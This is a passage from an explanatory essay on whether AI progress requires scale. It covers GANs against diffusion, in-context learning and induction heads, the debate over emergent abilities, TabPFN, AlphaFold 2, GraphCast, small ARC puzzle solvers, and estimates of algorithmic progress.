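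The published scores also suggest that the answer depends on how varied the images are. In Rombach and colleagues' results, ProjectedGAN, a GAN from 2021, beat latent diffusion on faces, churches and bedrooms, with FIDs (lower is better) of 3.08, 1.59 and 1.52 compared with 4.98, 4.02 and 2.95. On COCO captions, which can describe almost anything, latent diffusion scored 12.63 and another GAN scored 26.94. But that GAN had only 75 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the latent diffusion model, so its worse score could reflect either a weakness of GANs or a lack of scale.

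*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) tested more directly whether GANs could benefit from the resources that developers were giving to other generators or had already reached their limit. The team trained GigaGAN, a GAN with a billion parameters, on billions of images from the internet and described this as the first success at that scale. In their conclusion, quoted by the technology site Metaphysic, they call GANs "a viable option for text-to-image synthesis" and recommend scaling them further.

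This supports Branwen's prediction that large GANs would train successfully. It doesn't show that GANs needed only scale, because GigaGAN's team also designed a new architecture. The AI news site The Decoder reported that more scaling could bring GigaGAN to the level of the best generators, which implies that it had not fully caught up.

GANs also remained competitive on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL, with 166 million parameters, produced images of comparable quality to those from DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model with 675 million. Diffusion models also usually take longer to generate an image, so a developer who needs fast images from a fixed set of categories could do as well with a GAN a quarter of the size. For generating images from any text description, the competitive systems in these comparisons, including GigaGAN,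 had about a billion parameters or more. Latent diffusion, Imagen and GigaGAN each trained on at least 400 million images.

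## In-context learning

Of the three advances, in-context learning gives the best evidence that scale can lead to a discovery. OpenAI built GPT-3 with nearly the same method as GPT-2 and mainly enlarged the model and its training run. Brown and colleagues expected this to make the model better at learning tasks from its prompt, and it did. Researchers have since produced the same ability in models thousands of times smaller, but only within narrow families of tasks.

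### Few-shot prompts and model size

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a case for the model to complete. Given "cheval → horse, pain → bread, lait →", a model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "milk". GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, which was enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks.

Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of these models on three tasks. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. In the symbol task, the model has to remove stray characters from between the letters of a word, such as "t.a!b/l e".

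| Parameters | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 64 examples | Two-digit addition, no examples | Two-digit addition, 50 examples | Symbol removal, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 15.4 | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 100 | 67.2 |

Larger models did better on all three tasks, but the benefit of the examples didn't always grow with size. On TriviaQA, the examples added 3 points in the smallest model, 16 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and only 7 in the largest. Examples can't teach a model facts it doesn't know, so they probably helped mostly by showing what kind of answer to give.

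Symbol removal shows the effect of size most clearly. Examples raised the largest model's score by 59 points, from 8.3% to about 67%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored only 27% with examples, so they added at most 27 points. Brown and colleagues think the largest model learned this task from the prompt, since it could rarely do it without examples and such garbled words are unlikely to appear in its training text. They couldn't confirm this with certainty.

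With 50 examples, accuracy on addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5% when the model grew from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters. More examples could also lower accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of the sums right after one example, but only 55.5% after 50.

Another test, LAMBADA, requires the model to supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't show that the answer must be exactly one word, so Brown and colleagues wrote the examples as fill-in-the-blank questions. These raised the largest model's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's from 42.7% to 22.0%. The 2.7-billion-parameter model improved from 67.1% to 78.1%, well above the previous record of 68.0%, set by a 17-billion-parameter model. A better prompt produced this 11-point gain without further training, which counts against the claim that every advance requires a larger model.

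Was scale necessary to discover in-context learning? The idea is much older than GPT-3. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2001 on networks that take examples of a task as input. But *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier researchers had designed the training to produce this ability. GPT-2 and GPT-3 acquired it just by learning to predict text. GPT-2 got 4% correct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 got 29.9% when given examples.

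The history of in-context learning supports the discovery claim (that only those who work at large scale find new methods) better than the history of CLIP or diffusion does. The small experiments that explain in-context learning came after GPT-3, and several of the papers reporting them begin by citing it. Smaller models could have shown a simple form of the ability earlier, but researchers had much less reason to look for it.

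### Fitting a function from examples

Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, to learn from examples without any text. For each training prompt, a program picked a random linear function, which multiplies each number in an input by a hidden weight and adds up the results. The prompt listed inputs and their outputs, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs that came before it. The loss was the squared error, averaged over all positions in the prompt.

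Suppose there are only two weights, 2 and −1, and the model has to predict the output for the input (3, 2). The right answer is 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4. The program draws the weights from a bell curve centred on zero, so zero is the best guess for any weight that the examples don't determine.

| Examples so far | What they reveal | Best prediction for (3, 2) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 16 |
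| (1, 0) → 2 | The first weight is 2 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 4 |
| (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1 | The second weight is −1 | 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4 | 0 |

The real functions had 20 weights, so 20 examples were enough to determine them. Least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such functions, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

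The model hadn't simply memorised the 32 million functions it saw in training, since using the closest match would have given an error of about 0.2. Training took roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D, counting each input or output as a token. That is about a two-millionth of what GPT-3 needed.

The method the transformer learned is less general than least squares. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have been exact. Even on this simple task, larger transformers made smaller errors, and they usually did much better on unusual inputs.

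The team also trained transformers on harder kinds of function, including decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. After 100 examples of a new tree, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a popular program that fits many decision trees to a dataset, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when given the data in a more convenient form. But the transformer had already been trained on many trees of exactly this kind, while XGBoost had to learn each tree from its 100 examples alone.

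Better training methods mattered too. Garg and colleagues began with functions of five weights and added more as training went on. A model trained this way up to 50 weights came close to the best possible result, while one that started with all 50 had learned almost nothing after the same number of steps.

### Which training data produce it

Garg and colleagues' prompts gave the model direct practice at learning from examples. Ordinary text doesn't provide this practice, so Chan and colleagues investigated why language models develop the ability anyway. They trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, and the model had to label a ninth.

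In the main experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its parameters. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could instead look up its label there. The test used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model had to look back at the sequence to find the right label.

Several properties of the training data made the models better at in-context learning. One was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times. In-context learning also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, with each appearing less often, and again when rotated and flipped versions brought the total to 12,800. Giving characters more than one label or more varied handwriting also helped. Text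 has all these properties. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, and many words change their meaning with the context.

More training could make in-context learning worse, as some models began by using the sequence and later switched to memorised labels. In most experiments a model was good at either in-context learning or recalling memorised labels, but not both. It could do both when the frequency of characters followed Zipf's law, so that the second most common appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this law.

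The type of network also mattered. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never did better than chance. But transformers also failed when they trained on the wrong kind of data. These experiments therefore required both the right network and the right data, but not a very large model. The transformer represented each item as a vector of 64 numbers, compared with 12,288 in GPT-3.

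*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) measured how many different tasks a model needs in training. It trained transformers on linear functions, as Garg and colleagues had, but varied the number of functions while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. Models trained on up to about 64 functions solved those almost perfectly but couldn't solve new ones. In small transformers, this changed at about 2,900 functions. Above that number, they learned much as if every training sequence had used a new function. Training four times as long made little difference.

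Garg and colleagues got similar results. Their model learned something useful from 1,000 functions and did almost as well with 10,000 as with an unlimited supply. The two experiments differ in detail, so their results agree only roughly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, describes this as a race between two parts of the network. One learns to use the context, while the other memorises the training tasks. The model can handle new tasks if the first becomes useful before the second has memorised everything. On this account, variety matters because it slows memorisation. A developer may therefore need more varied data rather than more data, though for language the easiest way to get variety is to collect a huge amount of text.

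### Attention heads that copy patterns

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examines the mechanism behind in-context learning in language models. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which pick out earlier tokens and pass on information from them. The researchers found pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern.

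Suppose a story introduces Ada Quill and later mentions "Ada" again. The first head has already attached to each token a record of the one before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Ada". When "Ada" reappears, the second head locates the token with that record, "Quill", and makes the model more likely to predict it. The team calls this second head an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

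Induction heads require at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that in every one with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on. In the same period, the models gained most of their ability to use context, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. When the team changed the design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Turning off the heads in small models removed much of this ability.

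The team's evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational. They argue that large models probably work the same way because the behaviour changes smoothly with size. A later experiment partly supports this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) turned off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to use the context. Turning off the same number of other heads had little effect.

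Induction heads may also explain why burstiness helps, since copying is useful only when items repeat. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that these heads take longer to form when the context is longer. It suggests that bursty data reduce this delay by bringing related items closer together.

### TabPFN

TabPFN applies in-context learning to tables, such as patient records with a column to predict. Most programs for this task must be retrained for every table. TabPFN takes the rows with known answers as a prompt and predicts the missing answers without changing its parameters.

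*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains how the training works. The developers write programs that generate artificial tables, some by simulating causes and effects and others by using random neural networks. Training repeatedly generates a table, hides some of the answers and adjusts the model to predict them. If this goes well, the model's predictions approach the best possible under the assumptions built into the generators. Garg and colleagues used the same approach with a much narrower range of relationships.

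Later versions can read much larger tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the limits that the developers recommend:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFNv2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 |

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025), by the developer, Prior Labs, reports that on TabArena-lite, a standard benchmark, version 2.5 beat every other model that makes its predictions in a single pass. It did even better after further training on real tables, so training on artificial data alone had left room for improvement.

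Independent results for TabPFN-3 are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares it with XGBoost on eight medical datasets, scoring both from 0 to 1. TabPFN-3 scored higher on four and lower on four, and many of the differences were tiny. Its clearest losses were on two sets of intensive-care records, where it scored 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 and 0.759 to XGBoost's 0.792. A version with only 12 of its 24 blocks of layers intact scored within 0.003 of the full model on every dataset, so much of its depth seems unnecessary for these tasks.

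The newest version came out in September 2026. Its paper, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), cites projects that have adapted the approach to forecasting time series, estimating causal effects and classifying the nodes of a network. In-context learning can therefore be useful without a large language model. Researchers call TabPFN a foundation model too, but it can adapt to many datasets without having been trained on text from the web.

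### Do large models learn from the examples?

Garg and colleagues' model must have learned new functions from its prompts, but that doesn't prove language models do the same. A language model given the prompt "A wonderful film → positive, A dull film → negative" may learn the rule from the examples or just recognise a familiar task. Brown and colleagues left open which GPT-3 was doing.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in the prompt's examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer. This suggests that the models could already do the tasks and used the examples mainly to identify which one was required.

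*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used a harder test, reversing the labels in the examples so that positive reviews were marked negative and vice versa. A model that follows the examples should give the reversed answer, which counts as wrong. In many model families, reversing more labels lowered the accuracy of large models but not of small ones. The small models seem to have relied on what they already knew, while the large ones learned the new rule. On at least one dataset, SUBJ, however, models of every size followed the reversed labels.

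Size wasn't the only factor, though. On two of the datasets, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing even with correct labels. The largest versions of InstructGPT and Codex, which OpenAI had built from GPT-3 with further training, scored over 80%.

Randomizing labels and reversing them are different tests. With two possible labels, random ones are right about half the time, so they follow no consistent rule and a model can still do well without using them. Reversed labels consistently contradict what the model learned in training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate, so the labels can matter.

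*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 examples per prompt and got the same pattern in models with and without instruction training. It treats the reversed labels as noise, which makes the result look less favourable to large models. Scale seems to make models more responsive to their prompts, which helps when the examples are correct, but large models are also more likely to copy any mistakes.

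### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Many of the examples involve few-shot prompts, where models score no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. If such abilities are common, developers can find them only by training larger models, which would strongly support the discovery claim.

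Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, scores such as exact match give no credit for a partly correct answer, while measures such as the probability of each token often improve smoothly. Suppose a model must get all five tokens of an answer right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each token right 50% of the time, it will get 3% of the answers right. At 70% per token it will get 17% right, and at 90% it will get 59% right. The score therefore stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the underlying ability grows steadily.

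*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) shows the same thing in a real benchmark. It gave 19 models questions in Korean that take several steps to answer. Scores stayed near zero as training compute rose, then jumped between Exaone3.5-32B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B has less than half as many parameters but trained on three times as many tokens, so it took only about 1.3 times as much compute. The paper then scored each step separately and used the weaker models' scores to predict those of the stronger ones. This worked for every step except the last, which in one group of questions was only a simple division. The paper concludes that small errors had built up over the steps.

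*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that some jumps remain even under smooth measures. In some cases, whether a model of a given size learns an ability depends on the random seed used in training. The average over many such models rises gradually, but each one either learns the ability or doesn't. Similarly, when Garg and colleagues trained their model without starting from easier functions, its loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, although its size never changed.

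*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once the training loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous measures. They propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This matters for whether scaling is necessary, because a developer can reduce the loss with better methods or data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, as well as with a larger model. An ability that depends on the loss may therefore appear first in a very large model and later in a much smaller one.

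The same article quotes Sheng Lu and colleagues, who argue that many supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If so, large models improved at many tasks because they got better at using their prompts, not because they acquired dozens of separate abilities at different sizes.

Smooth measures would let a small laboratory detect a developing ability before it's good enough to use. That weakens the discovery claim, but only if researchers already know what to measure. Users also need the whole answer to be right, so a model that gets most steps of a calculation correct may still be useless to them. A jump that appears only in the score can therefore still mark the point at which a model becomes worth using.

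### From one kind of task to many

The small experiments show that in-context learning needs little scale, but most of them cover a single family of tasks. Garg and colleagues usually trained a new transformer for each kind of function. One trained on the outputs of small neural networks could also learn linear functions, but it made larger errors than least squares. TabPFN is much more versatile, though its problems must be in the form of a table. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic with the same parameters, using instructions in ordinary language. Across 42 benchmarks, its average score rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't.

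GPT-3 still failed at some tasks. It scored below 1% at spelling words backwards, even after 100 examples. On one version of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored 34.0% with examples, about the same as random guessing.

The dispute over labels helps explain why handling many kinds of task is harder to achieve than the basic mechanism. If examples mainly help a model recognise a task it learned in training, the training data must have included something similar, and the model must have enough parameters to store what it learned. If larger models can also learn new rules from their prompts, they still need knowledge of language and the world to interpret the examples. Either way, the model needs broad training, and nobody has yet obtained GPT-3's range from the narrow training that was enough for linear functions.

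This supports the view that general capability needs broad data and a lot of compute. But it doesn't show how much compute is needed, since later models such as Chen and colleagues' growing transformer seem to need far less than GPT-3 models of similar ability.

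## Small specialised systems

Many valuable problems can be solved without the range of abilities that GPT-3 got from its broad training. A system that predicts protein shapes doesn't need to translate text or answer trivia questions. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, the best-known specialised systems of the early 2020s, had far fewer parameters than the large language models of their day, and each beat the best existing method on a problem scientists had worked on for decades.

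### Protein structures and weather forecasts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the position of every atom in a protein except hydrogen from its amino acid sequence.

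The program first looks up related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network then builds a table with an entry for each pair of amino acids. It updates the entries in groups of three because the distances between three amino acids limit one another. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A can't be more than 11 ångströms from C. A final stage moves and rotates each amino acid in three-dimensional space. Laboratories had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, and Jumper and colleagues credit the network's built-in geometry with helping it learn efficiently from such limited data.

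DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the world's weather up to ten days ahead. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours from now. Feeding each prediction back in gives a ten-day forecast after 40 rounds. Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer, but GraphCast contains no such equations. Its main built-in knowledge is a mesh of points spread evenly over the globe, with short and long links between them. It learned some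 physics indirectly, because its training data, 39 years of past weather, came from combining observations with a conventional forecasting model.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, the leading conventional forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. Training to reduce average error encourages blurry forecasts, which could have given GraphCast an unfair advantage. When Lam and colleagues blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its error, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of the combinations. They left out rainfall because their records of it were unreliable.

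| | AlphaFold 2 | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 93 million | 36.7 million |
| Training hardware | 128 TPU v3 cores (Google's AI processors) | 32 TPU v4 chips |
| Training time | About 11 days | About four weeks |
| Training compute at the chips' top speed | 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Result | Error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method | Lower error than HRES on 90.3% of targets |

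The compute figures are upper limits, because chips rarely run at top speed. DeepMind trained six AlphaFold models, one preliminary and five final. Even if each took the full 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, together they would have used about a seventh of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 also has about 1,900 times as many parameters as AlphaFold 2 and 4,800 times as many as GraphCast.

Small specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2 refute the claim that no advance happens without larger models. AlphaFold 2's rivals could use the same public protein structures, and several used one of the same sequence collections, so data alone can't explain its lead. But we don't know how much compute the rivals used, so we can't attribute its whole lead to its method.

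AlphaFold 2 was also a larger system than its parameter count suggests. It searches collections of billions of protein sequences, and removing two of these collections lowered its average accuracy on the contest proteins by 6.1 points out of 100. Its training compute was probably similar to GPT-2's. DeepMind developed both AlphaFold 2 and the other system discussed in this section, so they provide little evidence about whether researchers without a large laboratory's backing could have done the same.

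### The case against "bigger is better"

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) dispute the common assumptions that increasing scale improves performance and that all interesting problems need large models. They argue that researchers pay too much attention to scale, not that scale is useless.

In plots of benchmark performance against memory use, model size or training time, performance levels off on many tasks. A model using about 1 GB of memory did well at outlining organs in medical scans. For object detection, 0.7 GB was enough, or about 350 million parameters at two bytes each. Labelling every part of a scene could take 3 GB, or about 1.5 billion parameters.

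Decision-tree models made better predictions than neural networks on tabular data and were much faster. Varoquaux and colleagues also cite a study of seizures in people with epilepsy, in which deep learning predicted outcomes no better than logistic regression. A robot that could serve dishes used an image network with only 11 million parameters.

A plateau in a plot of benchmark scores against model size is hard to interpret. Size may have stopped helping, or the benchmark may have little room left for improvement. The models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

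In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained five sizes of one object detector to find solar panels on roofs in Madagascar, using at most 8,977 training images. The smallest version, with 2.6 million parameters, scored 0.459 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. Of the larger versions, which had up to 57 million parameters, only the one with 9.5 million scored higher, and by less than the difference between repeated runs. All five used the same training settings, which may have suited the larger versions less well.

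Increasing the image resolution from 416 to 1,280 pixels with a tenth of the data improved results about as much as using all the data at 416 pixels. Sharper images need more compute, so the best approach was still a form of scaling, applied to the input instead of the model.

Varoquaux and colleagues also argue that scaling uses too much energy, draws research away from health, education and the climate, and concentrates power in a few companies. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper to support a policy of deciding what a task requires and then choosing the smallest model that can do it. These objections to scaling may be sound, but they aren't evidence about whether scale is necessary. If scale is necessary, the concentration of power becomes a harder problem, because developers can't avoid it by choosing smaller models.

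The second of the two empirical claims, that some important problems don't need a large general model, has held up well. The first is too strong for general-purpose systems, since the "secret sauce" study attributes most of the performance of leading models to scaling. Such models could also do more than the plateau on general language benchmarks suggested. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that general reasoning systems achieved a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a world-level programming contest. But much of that improvement came from training models to reason at length, so the more modest claim that scale is one factor among many still holds.

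The claim about tables needs updating. TabPFN, the in-context learner for tables, now beats tree-based programs on some datasets and loses on others.

### A seven-million-parameter puzzle solver

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well a system learns new rules. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built the Tiny Recursive Model for such puzzles. It has 7 million parameters, and she trained it for ARC in about three days on four H100 processors.

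The Tiny Recursive Model gains depth by reusing the same two layers, whereas most networks add more layers. It starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and repeats this cycle three times. These updates make up one improvement step, equivalent to passing through 42 layers (3 cycles × 7 updates × 2 layers). The model can take up to 16 steps.

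Increasing the network from two layers to four lowered its score on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 87.4% to 79.5%, although both versions did a similar amount of computation. Each was trained on only 1,000 puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted because it had too little data.

The two-layer model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. This small, specialised model beat several leading general models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 15.8% and 1.3%. It did not beat xAI's Grok-4, which scored 66.7% and 16.0% in the same comparison.

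Later tests showed how specialised the model is. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public copy that scored 40.0%. To get that score, the program makes 1,000 variants of each puzzle by changing colours and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids, then chooses the most common answer. With one attempt at the original puzzle, accuracy fell to 29.25%. The model also reached most of its accuracy after the first round of updates, so the repeated reasoning added little once training was over.

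The model receives an identifier with each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced it with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. The model apparently ties what it learns about each puzzle's rule to that identifier. It therefore has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle, whereas a language model can use examples given in its prompt.

Scores on public puzzles can also overstate how well a system does on hidden ones. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a version of the Tiny Recursive Model that scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. After further training within the compute limits of the ARC Prize competition, it scored 6.67% on hidden ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a similar drop on ARC-AGI-1 for HRM, an earlier small network that inspired the Tiny Recursive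 Model, from a claimed 41% on public puzzles to 32% on hidden ones.

These results are still impressive for such small networks. Chollet and colleagues describe an even smaller one, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and learns each puzzle from scratch on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card.

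### Where general models have overtaken specialists

Specialised systems soon lost their advantage in accuracy on ARC-AGI-2. The table shows scores on hidden puzzles in late 2025, as reported by McGovern, Chollet and colleagues, and ARC Prize.

| System | Type | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, within competition limits | Specialist | 6.67% | Not reported |
| NVARC, the competition winner | Specialist | 24% | $0.20 |
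| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added software for refining answers | General model with specialised software | 54% | $31 |

In 2026, general models passed 90%, more than ten times the Tiny Recursive Model's score. Specialised systems were still much cheaper to run, at least in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 cost 11 times as much per puzzle as NVARC. But NVARC itself relied on general training, because it fine-tuned a pretrained model on each puzzle.

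The general models' lead didn't come from larger training runs alone. The refinement software repeatedly checked and revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers, which raised its score from 31% to 54% without changing the model. Chollet and colleagues also suspect that general models have absorbed knowledge about ARC puzzles from their training data. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because general models have since done well on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with unfamiliar interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

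Specialised systems still appear to lead in protein structure prediction in 2026. *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*, a 2026 review, still presents AlphaFold as the tool for this task. The review doesn't compare AlphaFold with general models, so this is weaker evidence than the ARC scores. It shows that a specialised system remains in use, but it doesn't show that general models have been tested and found worse.

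Chollet and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference. They argue that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the training data cover the necessary knowledge and the system can check its answers. An ARC solver can test a proposed rule on the example grids within seconds. Checking a predicted protein structure may take months of laboratory work, and the relevant data are aligned sequences and atomic positions rather than ordinary text.

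Weather forecasting is a poor fit for a language model because each six-hour step in GraphCast's forecast contains about 236 million numbers, far too many to write out one token at a time. A general model could instead do specialised tasks by running GraphCast or AlphaFold as a tool. The small system would still be needed, and it would contribute to general capability.

### How often do small systems fail?

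AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast are famous because they worked. CASP14 had 146 entries, and only one became widely known in biology. The 2025 ARC Prize competition attracted 1,455 teams, but the fourth-placed prize winner solved just 6.67% of the puzzles. These counts overstate failure because many entrants were probably just experimenting, but they also understate it because they omit projects that people abandoned before entering a contest or publishing a paper.

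A single success by a small system is enough to refute the claim that every AI advance requires scaling, even if failed projects go unpublished. Those missing failures matter for the bolder prediction that small systems could deliver most future progress. To judge that prediction, we would need to know how often small systems and large models succeed on the same problems, chosen in advance. Even a complete list of failed small projects wouldn't settle the comparison, because large developers rarely publish their failures either.

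The successes also come from fields with unusually good data. Biologists had spent decades determining protein structures, and meteorologists had compiled a detailed record of the world's weather going back to 1979. Where no such archive exists, training a specialised system may first require expensive data collection.

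## Statistical studies of released models

Developers have released thousands of language models, and researchers can use these to estimate how much scale has contributed to progress across the field. They collect the training compute, release date and test score of many models, then fit a formula to estimate how compute and release date each affect the score. Comparing models released in the same month helps to show the effect of compute, while comparing models that used the same compute but came out years apart helps to show the effect of better methods and data.

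Later models tend to use more compute. If every developer had used exactly ten times more compute each year, no formula could separate the effect of compute from the effect of release date. The estimates therefore depend on models that break the pattern, mostly small ones released late.

### Halving the compute every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. This is the study by Anson Ho whose 22,000-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. The team started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the parameters (N) and training tokens (D) with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

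N_eff = N × e^(a × years) and D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

Here a and b are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Suppose both quantities double every 15 months. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls to a quarter in 15 months, or halves every 7.5 months.

Ho and colleagues found a median halving time of 7.5 months across different versions of the formula, which they round to eight, with an interval from about 2 to 22 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, halving every 7.5 months gives a 22,000-fold gain, halving every 22 months gives a 30-fold gain, and halving every two months gives a gain of more than 10¹⁶. The researchers doubt the fast end of this range.

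They combined their central estimate with the roughly million-fold growth in actual compute over the same period. Together, the two increased effective compute about 22 billion times. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute accounts for roughly 60% of that increase, with a larger share in later years.

No model in the data needed even 10,000 times less compute than an earlier one, so the total comes from extrapolating a trend. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which better methods change the scaling exponents, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. We therefore can't determine from the data whether methods improved steadily or whether a few inventions became more valuable as models grew.

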